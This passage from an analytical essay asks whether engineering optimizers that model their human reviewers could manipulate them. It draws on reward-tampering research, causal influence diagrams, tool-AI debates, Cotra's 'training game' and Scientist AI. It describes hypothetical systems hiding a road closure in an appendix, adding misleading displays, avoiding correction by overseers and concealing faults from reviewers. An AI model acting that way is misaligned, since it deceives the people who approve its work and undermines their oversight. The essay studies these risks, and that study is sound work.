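Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter discarded about 8 percent of the main training documents. A filter for knowledge of people would have to discard far more, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and much of it is about people. An optimizer without this knowledge would probably have to learn from another source, such as the program-generated virtual environments that Kumar and Garrabrant suggest. The language-model agents that now design energy systems learned from human text, so they already have this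 knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it alongside the question. This is a serious weakness for design work, because briefs often contain information about people. If a brief mentions that the council rejected the last plan over noise near a school, the optimizer has information about its reviewers, even if its developers kept such information out of its training.

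### Goals that are hard to state without people

Engineers can state the goal of a heat exchanger in purely thermal terms, but the goal of a city's transport system is much harder to state in purely technical terms. An optimizer that minimizes average travel time might cut the lines to outlying districts because few people live there, and the engineers may not have thought to forbid it. A model of people could help the optimizer predict that residents would object.

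Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to specify desired behavior in complex domains without human models. Under their proposal, people would have to turn each useful task into a precise problem that does not refer to people, perhaps with help from systems that also lack human models. In the vase simulation, someone would have to list every object the robot must not break, whereas Shah and colleagues' program could infer some of the list from the room.

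Some of the work can be divided between an optimizer that is ignorant of people and human planners. The optimizer could design the tunnel ventilation or the shape of the rails, while the planners chose the routes and stops. The planners would still have an independent check on the technical parts, but the city might miss better designs that require changing the technical parts and the routes or stops together. Kumar and Garrabrant also accept that modeling people could be the best way to do some tasks. In that case, developers who avoid it will be at a disadvantage against those who don't.

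### Human oversight as a source of information

Another objection came up when Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher and the first author of the vase study. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) contains the transcript and a summary by Shah. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that some tasks call for more human modeling than others. Shah thinks it is worth steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He also thinks that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people provide the feedback that trains it.

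Garrabrant pointed out that feedback can teach a system about people even when the task has little to do with them. Suppose engineers are training an optimizer to design fans. If they grade only results, such as airflow and electricity use, the grades contain little information about the engineers. If they also grade the optimizer's reasoning, the grades will reflect which arguments they find clear, familiar or suspicious, and the optimizer can learn to predict those reactions.

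Shah accepted the point and said he had not appreciated it before the conversation. He suggested that feedback on reasoning might increase the amount of human information in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. He thought the increase might be 1 percent in a sales system, which already needs a great deal of human information.

This creates a dilemma, because both men consider feedback on reasoning valuable. Without it, a system may need something like evolution to discover how to reason, and people may not understand the result. But feedback also teaches the system about its overseers. Garrabrant regarded these as different kinds of risk and wanted researchers to work on both. Developers could reduce the second risk by reading the system's reasoning without training on their verdicts. Their choice of which systems to keep would still favor reasoning that looked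 good to them, but Kumar and Garrabrant consider this outer-loop pressure weaker.

Shah also doubted that ignorance would protect people from much more capable systems. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people could not successfully turn against them if it knew nothing about them. But he thought a far more intelligent STEM AI might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could then learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant did not want to rely on the approach forever. He hoped such a system could develop technology that would make a safer approach possible.

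### What an overseer can tell apart

By the time of this conversation, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He worried less that a system that predicts people would spontaneously begin to manipulate them, and more that an overseer could not tell whether it was predicting or manipulating them. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw "no hope" of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate a person from one legitimately doing work that involves people.

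His claim is plausible because the two distinctions require different evidence. If a system has no reason to think about people, an overseer only has to detect whether it is doing so, but if its job involves people, the overseer has to detect what it intends to do with its knowledge of them. For example, finding that the transport optimizer has learned that reviewers skim appendices would not show whether it intends to use this to inform or mislead them.

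Even detecting whether an optimizer models people is difficult. Garrabrant compared it to preventing a credit-scoring network from using race. Developers can train a second program to guess each applicant's race from the network's internal activity, then adjust the network until the guesses fail. He thought a check for human models would have to work much better than this. A comment on *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* raises a further problem. The second program isn't given an applicant's race, so a correct guess is evidence that the network contains that information. But general facts about people don't change from case to case, so the second program could learn them itself and answer correctly even if the network didn't contain them.

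Shah, who was more optimistic about oversight, thought a plan that relied on it was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoided human models. Garrabrant also thought his own approach was unlikely to succeed, but he was dissatisfied with every alternative and wanted to try more than one. Neither based his estimate on measurements, and much of their disagreement is about how well people will learn to inspect AI systems.

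If Garrabrant is right about what overseers can detect, his rule would severely restrict ordinary design. It would allow a heat exchanger optimizer but not a heat pump optimizer that uses a demand forecast. To stop an optimizer from learning how to mislead buyers about running costs, an overseer who can detect only that it is modeling people would also have to stop it from learning that buyers hate noise. To forbid only the first, developers need a test based on what the optimizer gains from its knowledge.

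## The view that the objective and the feedback decide

Researchers who study reward tampering ask whether changing people would raise the optimizer's score, and they treat what the optimizer knows about people as secondary.

Reward tampering is raising the score by changing the process that produces it, such as the code that computes the score or the people whose feedback trains the system. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from gaming, which is reward hacking that leaves that process unchanged, as with the steel bar's negative thickness. A transport planner would be tampering if it flattered its reviewers until they graded more generously.

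The main argument for this approach is that it might keep working as systems become more capable. Hiding facts about people from an optimizer works only until it infers them. Everitt and Hutter's team expect barriers protecting the reward process to fail similarly, because a capable enough system may get around most defenses. But if an optimizer gains nothing by changing people, greater ability gives it no new reason to try. Developers therefore need to know before running a search whether its objective rewards changing people.

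### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A square is a decision the optimizer makes, a diamond is the score it maximizes, and a circle is anything else that matters, such as the price of steel or a buyer's opinion. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the optimizer has the information from the node where the arrow starts when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop, so a repeating process needs new nodes for each round.

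To check whether an optimizer could gain by controlling something, start at the decision and follow the arrows forward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when it contains this route, possibly with other variables along the way:

decision → X → score

An optimizer has an incentive to control something only if that thing affects its score and its designs can change it. A heat pump optimizer has no incentive to control the weather, because the weather affects running costs but no design can change it. It also has no incentive to control how tidy the pump looks on the wall if looks don't affect the score.

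A separate test determines whether the optimizer could gain by observing a variable that its decision doesn't affect. The analyst draws a dotted arrow from the variable to the decision, then checks whether the variable and the score could still be statistically related when the decision and everything else the optimizer observes are held fixed. If so, observing the variable could help; otherwise the optimizer loses nothing by ignoring it, whatever the numbers in the problem are.

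These tests can give opposite answers. Buyers' dislike of noise is worth observing, but an optimizer that chooses only the fan can't change it. Buyers' opinion of the finished pump may be worth controlling even if the optimizer never observes it. This second case is the main objection to keeping the optimizer ignorant as a safeguard. Hiding buyers' opinions from it removes a dotted arrow, but the solid arrows from the design to the opinions and from the opinions to the sales remain.

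Hiding a variable may not stop an optimizer from responding to it. In the university example from *Agent Incentives*, the program that predicts grades never receives an applicant's race. But race affects which high school the applicant attended, so a program that uses the high school still responds to race. To prevent this, the university has to withhold the high school too.

### Three diagrams for one heat pump

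The manufacturer in the earlier example can build heat pump A, which is cheaper to buy, or heat pump B, which is cheaper to run. Suppose it can also add a display to the casing that shows "money saved" in large green figures, calculated against an outdated electric heater. The display costs nothing and doesn't affect performance, but it improves buyers' impression of the pump and adds 0.5 to the attractiveness score *u*.

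In the first diagram, the objective is to minimize lifetime cost:

design → price and running cost → lifetime cost

An arrow also runs from the design to buyers' impression, but no arrow runs from there to lifetime cost. The optimizer picks B, and adding the display doesn't change its score.

In the second diagram, the objective is the share of households that a demand model predicts will buy. The manufacturer fitted the model to past sales and froze it before the search began:

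design → price and running cost → predicted share

The model's weights also affect the predicted share, but the design can't affect the weights. The display could still win over real buyers and raise real sales, but neither would change the predicted share. If the model includes only price and running cost, the optimizer picks A, and the predicted share is 50 percent with or without the display.

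In the third diagram, the objective is real sales, and there are two routes to the score:

design → price and running cost → sales

design → buyers' impression → sales

The second route meets the condition for an incentive to control buyers' impression. The display raises A's *u* from 0 to 0.5 and its share from 50 percent to *e*^0.5/(1 + *e*^0.5), or 62 percent. A price cut of £500 would have the same effect. Even B would win 52 percent with the display, more than A without it, so the display now matters more than the choice of machine. The optimizer can find this out by trying several displays and keeping the one that sells best.

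Everitt and colleagues proposed the equivalent of the second diagram for systems that recommend posts. Developers would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, rather than for real clicks. The system would then get no reward for changing the user's opinions, but would still get one for offering posts the user already likes. Their condition is that the model must predict what the original user, unaffected by earlier posts, would click on. Developers might achieve this by training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

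The same condition matters for heat pumps. Suppose that earlier pumps had misleading displays, and that the demand model learned from their sales to add 0.5 for a display. The second diagram then has a new route, from the design through the display to the predicted share. The optimizer will add the display, which will mislead real buyers as it did before, although misleading them contributed nothing to the score. The optimizer would also add a display if earlier displays had merely appeared on better-made pumps, as with the casing color. Freezing the model removes the gain from influencing real buyers, but the search can still exploit the model's errors, and exploiting some of them influences buyers as a side effect.

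Frozen models also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender. A system with a frozen model of that user would keep offering few political articles. Similarly, a public information campaign might lead heat pump buyers to count six years of running costs instead of three. They would then prefer B, but the frozen model would still rank A higher.

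The manufacturer can solve this by refitting the model to recent sales. But those sales include the effects of whatever display the last search chose, so over two rounds the route through buyers returns:

first design → buyers' impression → sales → refitted model → second score

The optimizer gains from this route only if it gets credit for the second score as well as the first.

### Objectives that people can correct

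Developers often correct mistakes in an objective after a system has started work, which gives the system another possible reason to influence people. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in the reward tampering paper with a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want only diamonds, but the first version of the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An agent that maximizes all the reward it will ever receive uses these squares so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, and then collects everything.

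One remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a later one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent predicts that a correction will change how it acts later, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A second version has the agent plan as though its current reward function will always direct its actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to change the rewards itself, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

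In engineering, the user might be a safety engineer who tightens the objective for a power grid controller after seeing the first designs. An optimizer that behaved like the first agent could gain by keeping the engineer satisfied with a dangerous objective. The second version would remove that gain if certain assumptions hold, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

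Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering don't carry over to recommender systems. A recommender's reward function counts clicks, and nobody tampers with it. The user is part of the environment the system acts on. Several of the remedies require that a person's hidden preferences have no direct effect on what happens next, but a user's preferences help determine the next click, just as a buyer's preferences help determine sales. Of the remedies they examine, only rewarding the system according to an explicit model of the user could transfer in principle, and that model goes out of date.

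### When the people who judge change

Freezing a model of people's preferences also assumes that the preferences they started with are the right ones to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues examine this assumption by modeling a person whose state of mind, θ, can change. Any version of the person can score any step the system takes, even a step taken before or after that version exists. An ordinary decision problem has one reward function, which defines the best policy, but here the designer first has to decide which θ scores each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

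In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If each step counts as Bob judges it at the time, three exposures add up to +100, and the system gains by converting him. If only his initial judgment counts, the system doesn't show him the theories. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the same rule makes it try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.

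Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that ends in approval can pay |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views or make the person unhappy later |
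| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the immediate step only | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
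| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of which may do worse than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

The initial reward is the closest to a frozen demand model, but serving it can leave people with outcomes they later regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet although the life would make him miserable. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it. The system changes him even though its objective ignores any change in him. A heat pump buyer can have a milder version of this problem. The buyer counts three years of running costs at purchase and prefers A, but after ten years of bills may wish the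 manufacturer had offered B.

These examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The two most cautious objectives did best, and by Carroll and colleagues' own rough ratings, neither led to clearly undesirable behavior in any of their five worked examples. But the constrained objective amounted to inaction in all five, and ParetoUD in four. This might be less of a problem for ordinary products. Nearly every version of a buyer would like a pump that is both cheaper and quieter, so a cautious rule would still let an optimizer make many improvements.

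Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have preferences free of outside influence. They cite research showing that people often form preferences while answering the questions meant to measure them, so a survey used to fit a demand model may already have influenced its respondents. They want designers to govern how AI systems shape preferences over time, and note that schools and public health programs already shape preferences deliberately. Designers would then have to decide which influence is acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues' comparison suggests that they can't do so with a simple formula.

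### Removing one route from the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective remedy. The designer identifies a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where the right outcome is hard to specify and harm is easy to cause on purpose. The optimizer then gets no credit for anything it achieves through that part, but keeps credit for everything else.

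For the heat pump, buyers' impression is the delicate part. The designer first chooses a default, such as pump A without a display, and estimates what impression buyers would have of it. The score for any other design uses that design's own price and running cost, but the default impression:

score = sales(price and running cost of the new design, impression under the default design)

With this score, the display adds nothing, and A's share stays at 50 percent. If engineers cut A's running cost by £30 a year, its *u* rises by 0.09 and its share rises to 52 percent, because the score still includes the effect of running cost.

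Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent plans as though the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, it takes the short path. This is an advantage over a demand model that nobody updates, because a path-specific optimizer could switch to pump B after the public information campaign without any incentive to change buyers' minds itself.

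The method is demanding for the designer, who must start with a correct causal graph and decide what counts as delicate. Running costs affect buyers' choices through their beliefs, so removing every route through beliefs would also remove the reward for making an efficient pump. The designer has to separate the effect of an accurate belief about running cost from the appeal of the green figures. If the display showed savings accurately, some of its 0.5 should count. Farquhar and colleagues describe such choices as complicated ethical decisions.

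The designer must also be able to observe the delicate part at least partially, which is hard when that part is a person's beliefs. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't determine how much of an effect came through each route, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. When a full simulation isn't available, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or holding it at its current value. Everitt and colleagues' frozen model of a user is an example of holding it fixed.

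Finally, the delicate part has to be stable, meaning it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to change it. This requirement is the most serious limitation. In Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender simulation, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, because users grew to like whatever they saw. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective has an influence incentive if all its best policies change people compared with inaction, whether or not the change improves the score.

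### What a diagram leaves open

An arrow means only that one thing can affect another. If buyers ignored displays, the third heat pump diagram would look the same, but the display would have no value. So Everitt and colleagues say in the reward tampering paper that a diagram can establish that there is no incentive, but never that there is one. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a display worth £500 to the manufacturer and one worth 50 pence have the same diagram.

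A system may not act on even a strong incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans call influence "learnable" if the system could gain from it, but say the system exploits it only if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. A manufacturer could apply this definition by running its search twice on simulated buyers, once where the display can change their impression and once where it can't. If only the first search adds the display, the gain from influence explains the choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly defines intention by why a system chose its policy. Its proofs use the same condition on the diagram, so if no route leads through buyers' impression to the score, the optimizer neither gains by changing that impression nor intends to change it.

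These conclusions are only as reliable as the diagram, and the easiest diagram to draw may leave people out. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. A diagram that contains only recorded clicks doesn't distinguish between them and has no node for either student's interests. It therefore shows no route through those interests, although the recommender can change them. Someone who draws the first heat pump diagram could make a similar mistake, because it leaves out any outer loop in which reviewers' opinions affect which version of the optimizer the developers keep.

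The analysis also assumes that the system pursues the score in the diagram. Everitt and Hutter's team set aside the possibility that a trained model has learned a goal of its own. A language model designing the heat pump might already have such a goal from earlier training, for instance if that training rewarded it for pleasing the people who graded its answers. It could then try to please the people who review its designs, even though lifetime cost gives it no reason to.

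## The view that capable optimizers will model their reviewers whatever the task

A system could gain by winning over its reviewers even if it was never trained to please anyone. A transport plan, for example, saves no travel time until a council approves it and contractors build it. Supporters of this view conclude that any system capable of planning for results in the world will predict how the people who approve and build its designs will act, whether or not its objective mentions them.

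### Approval as a step toward the result

Suppose a planning system has to shorten the average journey in a city as much as possible. Plan X would save 10 minutes but close a popular road, so the council would probably reject it. Plan Y would save less time, but nobody would object to it. The system also writes the report that the council reads, and it could mention the road closure only in an appendix.

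| | Saving if built | Chance of approval | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 minutes | 30% | 3.0 minutes |
| Plan Y | 6 minutes | 80% | 4.8 minutes |
| Plan X, closure in an appendix | 10 minutes | 60% | 6.0 minutes |

If the system is scored on travel time in a simulated city, it picks X, and the wording of its report doesn't matter. If it is scored on travel time in the real city, it predicts how the council will respond and prefers Y to an openly described X, which is just good planning. But by the same prediction, a misleading report on X would score better still. In both cases the objective is travel time, and approval has no value of its own.

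The causal influence diagram for the real city contains this route:

plan → approval → construction → travel time

The route meets Everitt and colleagues' condition for a possible incentive to control approval. Their method and this view therefore lead to the same conclusion about scores that depend on real results. They can lead to different conclusions about scores that don't, and about how often developers will need scores that do.

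Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that the most valuable tasks require capable optimizers. A person can tell a machine how to bake a cake step by step, but nobody knows the steps to a cure for cancer. Developers can only describe success and leave the system to find a way to achieve it, including a way past obstacles that nobody foresaw. Barnett and Gillen conclude that a system able to do this will behave as though it chooses its actions for their outcomes. The obstacles they discuss are mostly scientific, such as working out which data to trust. But an ethics board that refuses a clinical trial is also an obstacle, and there is no obvious reason why a general skill at getting past obstacles would not apply to it.

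This argument doesn't cover every task. Barnett and Gillen accept that AI systems can safely write simple programs, and designing a steel bar is even simpler.

### A tool that only makes suggestions

One response is to build a system that proposes designs and leaves every action to people. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued for this in a 2012 essay that *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* quotes at length. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. Agents and tools both work out the best action, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool summarizes the calculation. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, because neither of its steps is an instruction to make the user agree.

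The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that producing the summary is harder than it sounds. A map can show a whole route, but a chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. Some part of the program has to choose what to show the user, and to choose well it needs a model of what the user believes and how each possible explanation would change those beliefs. A tool that explains complicated designs therefore needs a model of the people it explains them to, even if the designs are purely technical.

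The danger then depends on how the program scores its explanations. If it scores them by their results, a false explanation that leads the council to build plan X scores higher than a true one that doesn't. Scoring them by whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs is safer but imperfect, because some predictions come true when people believe them. For example, a forecast that a district will decline can cause the decline by driving residents away.

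Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the designs. In his example, a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as the system predicts. Laboratory tests can settle some of these questions, but they take time, and a cure also has to be safe in patients.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more concerned with the search than with the explanation. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* is a reading guide to the section on tools in his book *Superintelligence*, where he defines tools as systems not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom argued that a powerful enough search can still behave like an agent. It may return a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted, and people then cause harm by following it. A search that also plans its own work might calculate that it would be more likely to finish if it had more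 computing power and people did not interrupt it, for example with a design review that can halt the project.

*Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* offers a good answer to part of this. A system that searches for the best thing to say will find persuasive things to say, but a system can instead search for the plan that would work best if people carried it out. Plan X then scores 10 minutes however bad it sounds, and hiding the road closure doesn't raise the score. One reader of the guide pointed out that the system has to reason as though it controlled the minds of the people who will act on the plan, and that it needs fixed rules for describing the plan to them.

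As with Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives, the system gets no credit for anything it achieves through approval. This is harder to arrange for long projects. If the council votes again on each phase of a ten-year transport plan, developers have to take every vote out of the score, along with the decisions of landowners and passengers who can also make the plan fail. But developers can't simply assume that passengers will use the trains.

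### The circuit that became a radio

A search can exploit something without a model of it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but these circuits were limited to ten transistors. An evolutionary program wired up each candidate on a board of programmable switches, sampled its output 20 times over two milliseconds, and bred new candidates from the best. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Because transistors almost never begin to oscillate by chance, candidates also scored points for a strong output, even if it was only noise.

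Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed stable long enough to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial. Nobody had given the program a radio receiver or any information about the computers.

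Other circuits depended on the equipment people used to examine them. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as an electrical path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These results are good evidence that a search can exploit anything that affects its measurements, including the measuring instrument, but they are weak evidence about reviewers. No circuit predicted a person or gained from anyone's opinion. Each test took about eight milliseconds, so the equipment could try roughly 100 circuits a second, whereas a council that votes once a month gives 12 answers a year. The search also earned partial credit for a strong output along the way, which a council's vote would not give it. Blind trial and error might discover what pleases millions of app users, but it would take far too long to discover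 what misleads a council, so an optimizer would need to get its knowledge of people from another source.

### What a language model knows before its first design task

Language models already have knowledge of how people react. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) explains that a model trained on text can predict one narrow kind by memorizing it, and many kinds moderately well from crude statistics. To predict many kinds very accurately, it has to learn more general principles, such as how cause and effect work and how people tend to think. A model can therefore learn how clients and inspectors react before anyone asks it to design anything.

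Cotra adds an argument about grading, because knowledge alone doesn't make a model aim at approval. In her scenario, a company trains a model called Alex to do the desk work of scientists and engineers. People grade its work on many tasks, from programming to business advice, sometimes using automatic measures. Their grades contain information about what they notice, believe and overlook. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

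When graders are mistaken, an answer that fits their mistake scores higher than a correct one. A model that works out what will look good can therefore score at least as well over training as an honest one, and better if even a few such cases occur. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". More careful graders make fewer mistakes, but fitting the remaining ones still raises the model's score.

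This could explain why a model would consider its reviewers during a task with no acceptance signal. If working out what graders want helped in thousands of earlier tasks, the model might do the same when it designs a fan. Cotra's scenario assumes that developers race to build the most powerful model they can and take only obvious precautions, and that this kind of training is enough to build such a model. She chose these assumptions to make the problem clear and does not claim that all are true. The scenario also doesn't establish that a model will carry the habit over to technical work. Experiments on metagaming, which is a model's reasoning about how people grade or oversee it, would need to test that.

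### From an approved design to a catastrophe

Predicting reviewers does no harm by itself, and it leads to catastrophe only if several other things are also true. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a national power grid and a panel of engineers reviews it.

The engineers must be unable to check the design fully. This problem occurs even in much simpler objects. Bird and Layzell report that it was hard to establish exactly how their evolved oscillators worked, even with the circuits on the bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent, and a simulation that included the expected stray electrical effects didn't oscillate at all. Engineers could insist on a controller made from parts they understand, but would give up whatever the unconventional design did better.

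The system must also gain from its reviewers' approval, or act as though it did. It gains if human ratings train it, or if its score depends on what happens after the controller is installed. If its only score comes from a simulator, it gains nothing from approval. This path to modeling reviewers then depends on a habit left over from earlier training, or on developers keeping the versions whose designs pass review. It is conjecture that such a habit would appear in purely technical work.

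Society then has to depend on the accepted designs. This is partly true today, since engineers use optimizers to design circuits and aircraft. Cotra imagines it on a far larger scale, with copies of Alex designing computer chips and robots. The better chips run more copies, and research soon moves too fast for people to follow. The company ends up judging the work by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. Cotra compares its researchers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. AI already speeds up some research and engineering, but an acceleration this extreme remains conjecture, as do AI-designed weapons on which a country's defense depends.

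Finally, a fault has to spread before anyone finds it. This happened with Volkswagen's defeat device, although people had put it there. How far a fault spreads depends heavily on the speed of adoption. If a fault takes two years to appear and the number of controllers in service doubles every six months, 16 times as many will be running by then.

The fault could be an ordinary error that the reviewers overlooked or a feature that the system hid on purpose. The second possibility requires the system to have a goal that extends beyond the review, and it is the most speculative part of the path. It would also be the most dangerous, because a hidden feature could make every controller, including the backups, fail at the same time.

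If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all four would be true in one case out of 16. But they are not independent, because a more capable system would probably produce designs that are both harder to check and more attractive to install. Evidence for one condition therefore makes others more likely.

### Simulators and slow institutions

Developers can remove the reward for modeling reviewers by scoring designs only in a simulator. Bird and Layzell explain why this works, though they were writing about the evolution of new sensors. A simulation contains only the interactions its programmer wrote into it, so a simulated circuit can't pick up a radio signal that the programmer left out. Likewise, a persuasive report can't raise a design's score in a grid simulator that contains no engineers.

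A simulator also leaves out real effects that matter, as the failed simulation of the oscillators shows. Developers therefore have to test designs in the real world eventually, and if the results count toward the next score, people may affect that score too. A simulator removes the gain from persuasion but leaves the opportunity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an AI system confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the operators who read its output. A model with a goal from earlier training could use that opportunity.

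Another reply is that a model can contain information about reviewers without using it. Cotra's account of text training gives good reason to expect models to have this information. Only the argument about grading gives a reason to expect them to use it, and that argument depends on graders making mistakes regular enough for a model to learn.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the later part of the path. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and institutions take decades to adopt powerful technologies, and are slowest where failure is dangerous. They expect that AI systems will have to work reliably in minor roles before anyone trusts them with major ones. If the number of grid controllers doubled every two years instead of every six months, it would have doubled only once by the time the fault appeared, and engineers would have far fewer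 to replace.

This reply is convincing for ordinary errors, which small trials can reveal. It is weaker against a system that predicts its reviewers well enough to behave well during the trials but not afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. Their reply also depends on institutions remaining free to wait, but Cotra expects that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race ahead and everyone else would feel pressure to keep up.

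### Removing goals and keeping the knowledge

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of system called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals, and argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the risk of escaping human control. Unlike Hubinger's STEM AI, Scientist AI would keep its knowledge of people, but its designers would remove its goals and limit its actions to estimating probabilities. One part proposes theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions. An engineer could ask how likely a grid controller is to fail in a cold winter, or how likely an inspector is to miss the problem, and the system would have no goal that its answers could serve.

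The training data would separate facts from what people say about them. If a manufacturer advertises a heat pump as quiet, the system would record the claim and separately estimate whether the pump is quiet. It could then learn how sales talk works without learning to imitate it. Developers could also ask for predictions about an imagined world where the system's answers have no effect, which would prevent a forecast from making itself true.

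Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea mathematically. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never rewards it for those effects or selects it because of them. They prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

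Bengio and colleagues group untrained, randomly initialized predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward coordinating them, but they haven't measured either number. They also specify what the labeling of claims and facts must achieve but don't provide a method for doing it. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that developers build around the predictor.

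The last exception matters most for design, because design requires a search. An engineer could ask the predictor how likely reviewers are to approve each of 10,000 controllers and keep the one with the highest probability. Even if every answer were honest, the search would favor controllers whose faults reviewers overlook. The 2025 paper describes a similar danger, that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next. It proposes using a second copy to estimate each answer's probability of harm and block any answer for which that probability exceeds a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

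The ban on learning from consequences applies only within a single training run. If a deployed answer changes what people do, the developers may train a later predictor on the changed behavior. The answer's influence can then carry over from one training run to the next, as with the refitted demand model, although no predictor is rewarded for it.

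## Does short-term optimization remove the gain from changing people?

Making an optimizer myopic, so that it gets no credit for later effects, might stop it from gaining by changing people. For example, a heat pump app that gets credit only for today's satisfaction rating gains nothing by disappointing a household now to lower the household's expectations for next winter. Myopia might remove the gain from slow influence like this, but the optimizer would still gain from influence that works immediately.

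Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, are the best place to check this. They make many decisions, their users respond within seconds, and researchers have studied them in simulations and on real platforms.

### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when programs change the data they later receive, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making its users easier to predict. Such a shift isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data because the drivers brake.

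Krueger and colleagues use several terms for how an incentive relates to a program's training:

- An incentive is present if the behavior would improve the program's score.
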